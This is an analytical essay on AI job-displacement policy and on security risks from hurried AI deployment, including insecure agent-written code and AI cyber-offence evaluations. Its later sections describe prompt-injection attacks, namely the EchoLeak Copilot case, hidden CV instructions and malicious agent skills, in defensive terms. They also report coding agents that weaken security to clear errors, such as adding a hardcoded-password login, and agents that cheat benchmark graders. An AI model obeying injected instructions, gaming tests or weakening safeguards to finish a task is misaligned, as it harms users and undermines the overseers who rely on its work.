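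Danish policy protects workers' incomes and helps them move between jobs, but doesn't preserve particular jobs. Employers can dismiss people fairly easily, unemployment benefits are generous, and job centres expect people to search or train in return. In the winter of 2005–06, officials in two Danish regions randomly assigned some newly unemployed people to an early job-search course and frequent meetings with a caseworker. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that these people got jobs at a rate about 30 percent higher than people who received the usual service. Pieter Gautier and colleagues later found that other unemployed people in the same regions then took longer to find jobs, presumably because they were competing with participants for the same vacancies. Job-search help mainly works by matching people with vacancies, so it can't do much if AI makes vacancies scarce.

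### Help that never arrived

The biggest failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was reaching so few people. According to Leibenluft, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Approvals rose to nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration then tightened the programme, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. While Chinese imports were eliminating as many as 2 million jobs, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

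Some evidence suggests that better coverage would have calmed the political reaction. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 American election, job losses hurt the incumbent party more when foreign competition had caused them. The effect was larger where officials had turned down a higher share of the workers who applied for help. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher approval rates gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016. People who are promised help and then refused it have an extra grievance and someone to blame for it. Both studies concern voting rather than riots, but they fit the evidence that European budget cuts led to unrest.

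An AI version of TAA would probably have the same problem, because someone would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed occupations are to AI and found that they differ most for the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, according to Lichtenberg. If an employer uses AI instead of advertising a vacancy, workers can rarely prove it.

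Leibenluft therefore favours better support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for special cases. He adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid programmer displaced by AI much more than a cleaner laid off for another reason. Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick also want Congress to expand programmes for all workers, according to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. This costs more because some of the money goes to people who would have lost their jobs even without AI, but they need it too.

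### Support that starts automatically

Suppose Congress needs nine months to notice a wave of displacement, agree on a bill and start paying people. That delay is less than 4 percent of a twenty-year transition but a quarter of a three-year one, and in the faster transition many families would have used up their savings before the payments began.

Legislators can avoid this delay by deciding in advance what will trigger the payments. A law could, for example, extend unemployment benefits by six months whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. Payments would start without another vote and stop when the labour market recovered. A government short of tax revenue would need to pass a new law to cut them. Taxpayers would still bear the cost, though the government would mostly borrow to cover it during the shock.

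However, a trigger based on national unemployment alone would have missed the losses among young workers in the American payroll data. A better trigger might also use hiring rates and the employment of young adults. Brynjolfsson's dashboard already tracks 4.6 million workers in over 730 occupations in almost real time, although a government would need data from more than one payroll company. The trigger would sometimes go off in an ordinary recession, but this is a minor problem because extra unemployment benefits are useful then too.

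In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes different support for short and long disruptions. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, displaced workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance, all of which encourage them to find new work. If joblessness becomes widespread and persistent, the emphasis would move to a guaranteed income, since pushing people to look for jobs that don't exist would be pointless.

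### Basic income and what it would cost

The best American evidence on a guaranteed income comes from a trial organised by the research group OpenResearch in parts of Texas and Illinois. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate household incomes. Of these, 1,000 were randomly chosen to receive an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, while the rest received $50 a month.

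People who got the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their participation in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount, so each dollar of payments raised total household income by about 72 cents. Participants spent most of their extra free time on leisure. They did not get better jobs, and their wellbeing improved at first, but the gain disappeared after the first year.

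The payments did not make most people stop working, but they did not greatly change recipients' lives. The trial can't show how a basic income would affect unrest, because it paid a few people at a time when wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, and it did not test what happens when a whole town loses work. If AI made jobs scarce, it would matter less that some people chose to work fewer hours.

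The cost depends mostly on who is eligible. These illustrative figures are for the United States, with payments of $10,000 a year and a $30 trillion economy.

| Who receives $10,000 a year | Annual cost | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million displaced workers | $80 billion | 0.3% |
| 40 million displaced workers | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| All adults, about 270 million | $2.7 trillion | 9% |

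If AI displaced 10 percent of jobs, as Acemoglu expects, and nobody found new work, about 17 million people would qualify and payments would cost $170 billion. If each displaced worker had paid $10,000 a year in tax and now paid none, the lost revenue would double the total cost to the government, to about $340 billion.

A universal payment costs less than the figure in the table if people who still have good salaries pay most of it back in tax. It can also start quickly, because nobody has to work out who has been displaced. In 2020 the American government began sending pandemic payments about two weeks after Congress approved them. But $10,000 is far below what most professionals earn, so a universal payment of that size would prevent destitution but not make up for a lost career. Targeted support can be more generous for the same money if it reaches the people it is meant for.

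### Taxing the gains

Most countries rely heavily on taxes on wages, which will raise less if labour's share of income falls. These taxes also make employing a worker cost more than the worker's wage. If a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays American payroll tax of 7.65 percent, the total cost is $53,825. A machine that does the same job for $52,000 is cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more than the worker is paid. Lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital would remove that incentive to automate. They wouldn't save the job if the machine cost $5,000, but automation would then save enough money to compensate displaced workers.

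A tax on AI use or robots would raise money directly from the companies that automate, but it is hard to define what to tax. A spreadsheet, a spam filter and an AI agent that does a whole job are all software, and a tax on every use of AI would fall on a doctor checking a diagnosis as well as on an employer replacing staff.

The Hindustan Times article favors taxes on inheritance, land, natural resources and profits above a normal return. Suppose a company has invested $100 million, a normal return is 8 percent, and it makes $20 million. A 50 percent levy on the $12 million excess would take $6 million. An investment expected to earn exactly 8 percent would owe nothing, so in theory the levy shouldn't discourage it. But companies can move profits abroad, and an AI company that spends all its revenue on chips may report little profit during the years when displaced workers need the money.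 Legislatures can raise existing tax rates within a year or so, while a well-designed tax on excess profits would probably take longer.

### Public shares in AI

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals for sharing the gains from AI that it describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". The proposals include robot taxes, automatic increases in welfare support, and trials of a four-day week (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*). The Decoder reports that the paper also calls for higher capital-gains taxes on top earners and a fund that pays citizens directly from the growth AI produces.

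OpenAI's motives are open to question. It has an obvious interest in another of its proposals, that governments should treat access to AI as essential infrastructure (OpenAI, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*). Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, sees the paper mainly as self-promotion by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Those are good reasons to watch whether OpenAI supports these taxes when a legislature proposes one, but they don't make a wealth fund a bad idea. In August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and challenge its proposals (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

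A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets and can pay its returns to citizens, so they benefit when income moves from wages to capital. Taxpayers could buy the shares, or AI companies could issue new ones to the fund at the expense of existing shareholders. The main weakness is that a fund must be very large to pay people much. If a fund held $1 trillion and paid out 4 percent a year, each American adult would receive about $150. Paying each adult $10,000 a year would take about $68 trillion, over twice the annual output of the United States. Alaska's fund, which invests oil revenue, paid each resident $1,606 in 2019 after more than four decades of saving. A wealth fund is therefore no help in an emergency, although one that bought AI shares early could grow a great deal if AI companies did.

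Investors may also resist. In May 2026 an adviser to South Korea's president suggested a citizens' dividend from AI businesses, then withdrew the idea after the stock market fell by 5 percent. The Hindustan Times article points out that a public stake and a well-designed tax are economically very similar, but a stake may make people's share of the gains easier to see. That could help prevent unrest, since people are unlikely to feel compensated by a tax reform they don't know about. Countries without large AI companies can't take shares in foreign ones, so they would have to use taxes.

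### A say for workers and towns

Giving people money doesn't address the complaint that somebody else made the decision. Trade unions can bargain over which tasks an employer automates, how much notice people get and who receives the savings, as the video-game performers did in their strike. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, warned in August 2025 that without such bargaining employers may use AI to cut costs and keep the gains. The think tank Autonomy has proposed "automation hubs", in which unions and employers would agree on how to introduce language models and could take some of the benefit as shorter hours. OpenAI's list also includes "efficiency dividends", meaning higher pay, better benefits or less work.

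Employers bear most of the cost of such agreements, and existing staff get most of the benefit. Where a union already exists, bargaining can begin with the next contract. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and a union can win protection for its members by letting the company hire fewer new people. No one represents unemployed graduates in that bargaining. Governments could require employers to consult staff about automation even where there is no union, but this may only make people angrier if they have no power to change the decision.

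Towns that lose a major employer need money as well as consultation, and the United States has also done poorly at providing it. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, a programme for communities that had lost jobs received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out. AI job losses may be spread across the country, which would make regional aid harder to target, but a city that relies on call centres could still lose much of its income at once.

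According to Guggenheim, support for a moratorium on new data centres has grown among Democrats in Congress. A moratorium would give residents time to negotiate over water, land and electricity bills. It would do little to protect a local bookkeeper's job from AI, because her employer can rent computing power from a data centre hundreds of miles away.

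## How hurried deployment leaves AI systems open to attack

Flaws in AI products can build up much faster than the grievances that lead to unrest, because a company can release a new system to millions of customers in a day. Many of these systems are untested, meaning that people start relying on them before anyone has measured how they behave under attack or in unexpected conditions. The company will usually have run some tests, but these mostly check that the product does what customers want and don't show what an attacker could make it do.

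### Why companies release too early

A developer earns money from a new feature as soon as customers pay for it, but a security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, as Barak points out in his Windows on Theory essay. Even then, other people often bear the cost.

Suppose a new AI assistant would earn a company $2 million a month, and three months of security testing would cut the chance of a serious breach from 10 percent to 2 percent. A breach would do $100 million of damage, of which the company would pay $20 million and its customers the rest. Testing would cost the company $6 million in lost earnings and save it $1.6 million on average, so it would release the assistant straight away. If it had to pay for all the damage, testing would save it $8 million on average, and it would be better off waiting.

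The temptation to hurry is greater if a rival might win the customers in the meantime. Customers can't do much to correct this, because they can see in a demonstration what a product does but not how secure it is. A careful company therefore struggles to charge more for better security.

Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, expects companies to give AI systems jobs they can't do reliably, either because the systems are cheaper than people or because managers believe the hype. An employee given a task beyond her abilities will usually tell someone and then learn how to do it, but a model will attempt the task anyway, and people may not notice that it has failed.

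Early release has some advantages. Customers use products in ways that no tester would think of, and a company that runs its product on its own servers can patch it for everyone at once. Those are good reasons to let a small group try a product with limited access, but much weaker reasons to connect it to a million inboxes.

Barak thinks AI could eventually improve the incentives. TeX, a typesetting system, is one of the few complex programs with almost no bugs. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed faults since. Few companies could afford to do that, but if AI made programming nearly free, they would no longer have to choose between new features and repairs. So far, though, cheap AI-written code has not been secure by default.

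### Insecure code written by AI

In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts what an AI agent writes with little or no review. People usually describe what the program should do and leave out what it must never do. Suppose a shop owner asks for a page where customers can download their invoices, and the agent writes one that sends any invoice to any customer who asks for it by number. The owner logs in as a test customer, downloads the right invoice and publishes the page, unaware that customers can read each other's invoices.

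BaxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, was one of the first to test both whether AI-written code works and whether it can be attacked. In each of its 392 tasks, a model builds the server side of a web application, the part that stores data and answers requests. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote working code for 62 percent of the tasks. When the researchers attacked the working programs, they succeeded against about half of them on average.

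Later benchmarks tested agents on editing large existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked agents to add 186 features to real Python projects. The feature descriptions didn't mention security, but the agents also received a general reminder to consider it. The agent that most often produced working code, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded on 57 percent of the tasks, but 79 percent of its working solutions were insecure. In one of them, every login worked correctly, but the password check ran faster in some cases than in others, and an outsider could use the difference to work out which usernames existed.

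The security company Endor Labs, which sells a product meant to fix the problem this benchmark measures, has since run an extended version with newer agents. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* covers 21 combinations of agent and model. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tests six leading models on 450 tasks, based on 150 vulnerabilities, in seven programming languages.

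| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest share that worked | Highest share that worked and passed the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 | 57.0% | 12.9% |
| Endor Labs | 200 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 | 91.3% | 25.1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. SWE-agent, using the same Claude model in both benchmarks, passed the security tests on 11.8 percent of tasks in the first and 7.8 percent in the second. But agents have clearly become good at writing code that works, and a high score for that is a poor guide to security. In Endor Labs' results, the Cursor agent produced as many working solutions with GPT-5.5 as with Claude Opus 4.6, but its solutions with GPT-5.5 were secure more than twice as often.

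Wu and colleagues found that the models avoided memory errors in 34 percent of attempts, but avoided revealing information they should have withheld in under 1 percent. A programmer can prevent many memory errors by checking the size of a piece of data, which is part of writing good code anyway. Whether a page should show a customer's phone number depends on who will see the page, and the request may not mention that.

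More ordinary testing doesn't do much to make software secure. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a file-import tool, expanded its own checks from 27 to 33 and fixed a fault they revealed. The rebuilt tool passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

Part of the problem is that users often don't ask for security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both working and secure rose from 25 to 46 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only about one point. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped write the tests, but that model ranked in the middle of those tested.

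Coding agents also copy flaws already in a project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, prepared two versions of 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The task was the same in both versions, but similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one. All five agents did worse in the less secure project, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91 to 42 percent, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same weakness. The gap was only about 8 points when agents built web applications that didn't depend on the surrounding code.

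When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 percent of the time.

### Flaws in applications already online

Benchmarks concentrate on tasks where security is known to be difficult, so their failure rates don't measure how many real products are vulnerable. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 publicly available web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, two popular coding agents. AI auditors looked for possible flaws, and two of the researchers checked each remaining candidate. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, two thirds of them serious, and 91 percent of the applications had at least one. A healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

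Over half of the flaws broke a security rule that the user's request probably never mentioned. Others came from haste. One agent wrote a login page with a note to add the password check later, but nobody added it, so the finished site let people in without checking their passwords. The sample came from a collection of 9,041 applications, in which the median project took just over eight days from its first recorded change to its last.

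The number of such applications could matter more than the flaws in any one of them. Lovable reported in early 2026 that people were using it to create over 100,000 applications a day. If a tenth of those went online and nine in ten had a flaw, that would add about 9,000 vulnerable sites a day, although many would have few visitors and nothing worth stealing.

### Do people write safer code?

None of these studies shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks usually lack human-written code for the same tasks, and that direct comparisons remain narrow.

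*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) is a large comparison of code written by programmers with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. The models tested are older than the agents people use in late 2026, so the comparison may be out of date.

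Schreiber and Tippe (2025) report a more reassuring figure in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They collected 7,703 files on GitHub that developers had attributed to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9 percent of them. But if 12 percent of files have a flaw, a project with 100 files, the median in Deng and colleagues' collection, would have about 12 flawed ones. Automatic scans can also miss violations of rules that depend on an application's purpose, such as which customers may see which invoices.

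Even if AI code were as secure per line as human code, the total number of flaws could still rise. According to Sun and colleagues, Google reports that agents generate 75 percent of its new code. People can't carefully review that much. A company that writes three times as much code but reviews the same amount as before will probably miss many more mistakes.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

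Secure code can't fully protect an agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in her CV telling the employer's AI system to rank her first. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any document as one stream of text. The developer can label the document as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model still sometimes follows them.

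Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models, which have to interpret a document's words to summarise it.

Ordinary tests miss an AI system's vulnerability to deceptive text because the people who write the test documents want the product to work. An assistant might correctly summarise 10,000 real emails without encountering one written to deceive it.

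The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best-known example. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching her emails, files and chats. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs reported that an outsider could send her an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. If she later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, and the instructions could make it send some of that information outside the company. She didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

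Microsoft filtered for hidden instructions and restricted outside links, but the researchers got around both protections. Each part of the product worked roughly as normal. The search found a relevant email, and the model followed instructions in plain language, so separate tests of each part could easily have missed the danger of combining them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the public announcement in June 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers.

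Models are getting better at resisting attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers one recent gain. Barak expects the improvement to continue and thinks people and AI together could be harder to fool than either alone, because they make different mistakes. Carlini, who researches similar attacks, was more pessimistic in 2025 and saw far too little progress on defences over the previous decade.

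An attacker who can try many times can exploit even a low failure rate. If a hidden instruction works once in 200 attempts and an attacker sends 1,000 emails, the chance that at least one works is over 99 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Fraudsters also send many emails to people, but people don't all share the same weaknesses, whereas copies of one model do.

### More access than the task needs

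The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. Carlini imagines a bank that uses a model to approve business loans, and someone who finds a string of characters that makes the model accept fraudulent applications. An employee may still notice the fraud if the model can only recommend loans, but if it can also pay out the money, the bank could lose millions of dollars on each of several thousand loans before anyone checks.

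Companies give agents too much access mainly because it is convenient. An agent that arranges meetings needs to read a calendar and send invitations, but the quickest way to set it up may be to give it the employee's whole account. Ordinary tests encourage this because a developer notices and adds access when the agent can't book a meeting, but the test still passes when the agent can also read the payroll files.

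Coding agents make a similar mistake when they repair a program by weakening its security. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their study to such repairs. In one case, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password written into the code. Inadequate limits on access were the most common flaw, present in 64 percent of the applications. An official record from 2025 describes the same weakness in sites generated by Lovable, where strangers could read users' data without logging in because the database rules were too loose.

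OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on a person's own computer, had a more dangerous flaw of this kind. It became extremely popular in January 2026, and users connected it to their email, messaging apps and files so it could do chores for them. At the end of that month, its developers patched a vulnerability that let an attacker take control of the agent if the user clicked a single malicious link.

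The vulnerability was an ordinary mistake in how the software handled web links and had little to do with the language model. The same mistake in a note-taking app might have exposed someone's notes, but in OpenClaw it could expose everything the agent could reach and let an attacker run commands on the computer. The attacker could also switch off the restrictions meant to contain the agent, because the stolen access covered those settings.

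Some products ask the user to approve each important action. This helps if the requests are rare and clear. But someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day will soon stop reading them, so her approval will offer little protection against a harmful one.

### Unsafe add-ons and dependencies

Even a carefully built agent can become unsafe when someone adds an outside component. Users of the AI agent OpenClaw could download "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach the agent a new task. In February 2026 the company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked in the public catalogue, about 12 percent, were malicious. Many looked like useful tools but included instructions to install extra software that stole users' passwords. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

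A malicious add-on for an agent can do harm without any harmful code. Its written instructions may be enough, because the agent treats them as guidance on how to do its work. A scanner that looks for known malware could miss a text file that tells the agent to copy private documents to a particular address.

Most software also relies on dependencies, which are components written by other people. A company usually tests its own code and assumes that the components are sound. But a component that is sound on the day of the test may become dangerous months later, when someone discovers a vulnerability in it or steals its author's account and publishes a harmful update. Suppose a product has 200 components, each with a one in a thousand chance of being compromised in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 18 percent. A single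 popular component can carry the same flaw into thousands of products, which makes supply-chain attacks possible.

Vibe coding makes it unclear who should keep an application's components safe. Deng and colleagues found supply-chain failures in 28 percent of the applications they examined, and 63 of the 73 flaws were in configuration files rather than the main code. Agents often left the user to do jobs such as updating components or keeping secret files private. An experienced programmer would know to do these things, but many people use coding agents because they are not programmers. Functional tests won't reveal the problem, because an application with an outdated component usually works normally.

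### What adversarial testing can and can't establish

In adversarial testing, people or AI systems try to make a product do something its owner did not allow. One successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists. Testers can repeat that attack later to check a repair, or use the same attacks to compare different versions of a product.

Deng and colleagues compared prompts and models by recreating the circumstances in which 70 of their vulnerabilities had arisen. Given a short, ordinary request, an agent using the mid-range model GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 26 percent of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut this to 11 percent. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 46 percent, apparently because the agent followed them too literally. Switching to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference. A company could use such results to choose safer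 settings, though no setting eliminated every flaw.

A test without failures is much harder to interpret. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of *n* attempts in a row without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3 percent, or up to 3,000 failures a day for a product that reads a million documents a day. Deng and colleagues applied the same rule to their own audit. Two outside researchers checked 20 applications and found nothing the audit had missed, which shows only that the audit misses something in less than about 15 percent of applications.

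The calculation also assumes that future inputs resemble the ones in the test, but attackers choose their inputs. If one phrase in ten million defeats a product's defences, a test with 1,000 random phrases will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every attack.

The agents behave inconsistently. Deng and colleagues ran each combination of task and settings three times, and the results differed across the three runs in 22 percent of cases. An agent that writes insecure code a quarter of the time will still pass three separate checks in a row about 42 percent of the time.

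The tests can be faulty too. Wu and colleagues' security experts rejected many existing tests because the tests inspected a program's text instead of its behaviour. An agent could pass some of them by adding the right comments. Endor Labs revised some of its scores after finding marking errors and forms of cheating by agents that its earlier checks had missed. Sun and colleagues note that a security test can only overestimate how secure a program is, because it can't try every malicious input.

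Mathematical proof can show that some programs behave correctly on every possible input, but it requires an exact statement of what the program must do. Nobody has an exact definition of which instructions in an email an AI assistant should obey. "Please send this to the finance team" may be a legitimate request from a manager or an attempt to steal a document.

Even a good test result applies only to the version that was tested. The supplier may update the model next month, or a customer may connect it to another tool. Flaws like EchoLeak appear only when several features work together, so the company would need to test the new combinations as well as the new tool. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, and one more tool adds 20 pairs and 190 sets of three. Each round of testing delays the next feature, and the company has the same financial reason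 to skip testing as it had before the first release.

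## How one software flaw becomes widespread damage

A flaw that testing misses can sit harmlessly in a product for years. Before it causes widespread damage, someone has to find it, turn it into a working exploit and use it on unpatched machines. Attackers usually move from the first machine to others on the same network or at connected companies. Disruption begins when they steal, lock or erase what an organisation needs, and it lasts until staff have rebuilt their systems.

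AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws, and faster to move through a network. It probably matters less in the last two steps, harm and recovery. The harm from a breakdown depends on who relies on the machine, and recovery often requires people to restore computers one at a time.

### The race between patches and exploits

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100,000 machines run the same file-transfer program, and its maker publishes a patch for a serious flaw. Owners fix half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

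$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t/30}$$

If attackers take 30 days to work out an exploit from the patch, 50,000 out of 100,000 machines are still exposed when they finish. If AI lets them do it in one day, nearly 98,000 are still exposed.

Faster exploits don't quite double the exposure here, because slow patching would have left half the machines open anyway. Under the same formula, they make a much bigger difference to people who patch quickly.

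| Time to fix half of the remaining machines | Exposed on day 1 | Exposed on day 7 | Exposed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 79% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| 120 days | 99% | 96% | 84% |

An organisation in the top row is almost completely safe from an exploit that takes a month to arrive, but four fifths of its machines are still exposed if the exploit arrives in one day. An organisation in the bottom row is at risk in both cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to patch within hours, not days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If owners fixed half of the remaining machines every six hours, about 6 percent would still be exposed after a day.

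Real patching is less regular than this. Some owners install updates overnight and others never do. A machine that outsiders can't reach may be safe without the patch. But when attackers find a flaw before the software's maker knows about it (a "zero-day"), no patch exists yet and every reachable machine is exposed.

### Why many organisations fail at once

Imagine 1,000 hospitals that each run their own booking system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each year, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals rent the same system from one supplier, and that system also has a 1 percent chance of failing. The average is still ten hospitals a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no hospital is affected, and in the other year all 1,000 lose their booking system at once.

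If an attack hits ten hospitals, they can send patients to their neighbours and hire specialists to restore their files. This stops working when a thousand are hit at once, because the neighbours have the same problem and there aren't enough specialists. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that surges of attacks can already leave some organisations unable to get immediate help from the firms they would normally call.

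Three events that predate current AI agents give some idea of the scale. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It spread by itself between Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. At the patching speed in the illustration, about a quarter of machines would still have been vulnerable. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. It cost the NHS £92 million, according to a British health department figure cited in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), and most of that money went on repairing computer systems afterwards.

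NotPetya followed in June 2017. Attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military, hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The software then spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at roughly $10 billion.

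The third event was an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. These were under 1 percent of the total, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but recovery took days because staff often had to repair each machine by hand. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

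The three sums aren't directly comparable because they cover one health service, the whole world and a group of large companies. But the two largest losses both came through software updates. Installing every update immediately is the best protection against a fast exploit, but it also lets a bad update reach everyone at once.

### What AI models have done on test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, which no earlier model had completed,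 in 3 of 10.

Like METR, AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It uses shorter hacking exercises and a success rate of 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That change raises the implied growth in a year from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

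These doubling times are rough. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so AISI, like METR, has trouble finding the models' limit. AISI also restricted how much text the models could process, which makes results comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could do with the models.

The bigger weakness of the early ranges was that nobody defended them. They had no security software to block the model and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with much stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had taken control of the range's most sensitive section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI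 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. A model that failed about 22 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate alarms and shut the intruder out. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

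Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A bank whose staff monitor its network all night has a defence that the simulated network lacked, but a small hospital may have neither overnight monitoring nor the simulated network's careful configuration.

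Cost may matter as much as the success rate. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If an attacker paid $168 per attempt and succeeded against only 2 percent of real networks, each break-in would cost $8,400 on average, which is little compared with what criminals can demand from a company that can't open its files. A skilled human team would be much more selective about its targets because its time is scarce.

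### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". It said in August that it could not rule out this rating, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had the rating.

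In tests run by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. In a separate test based on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two zero-days. The browser and operating system were real products, so these results are stronger evidence than AISI's ranges provide about the first stage of an attack, finding and exploiting a flaw. But OpenAI chose and graded the tests, and breaking one browser in a laboratory is only an early step toward disrupting a company that uses it.

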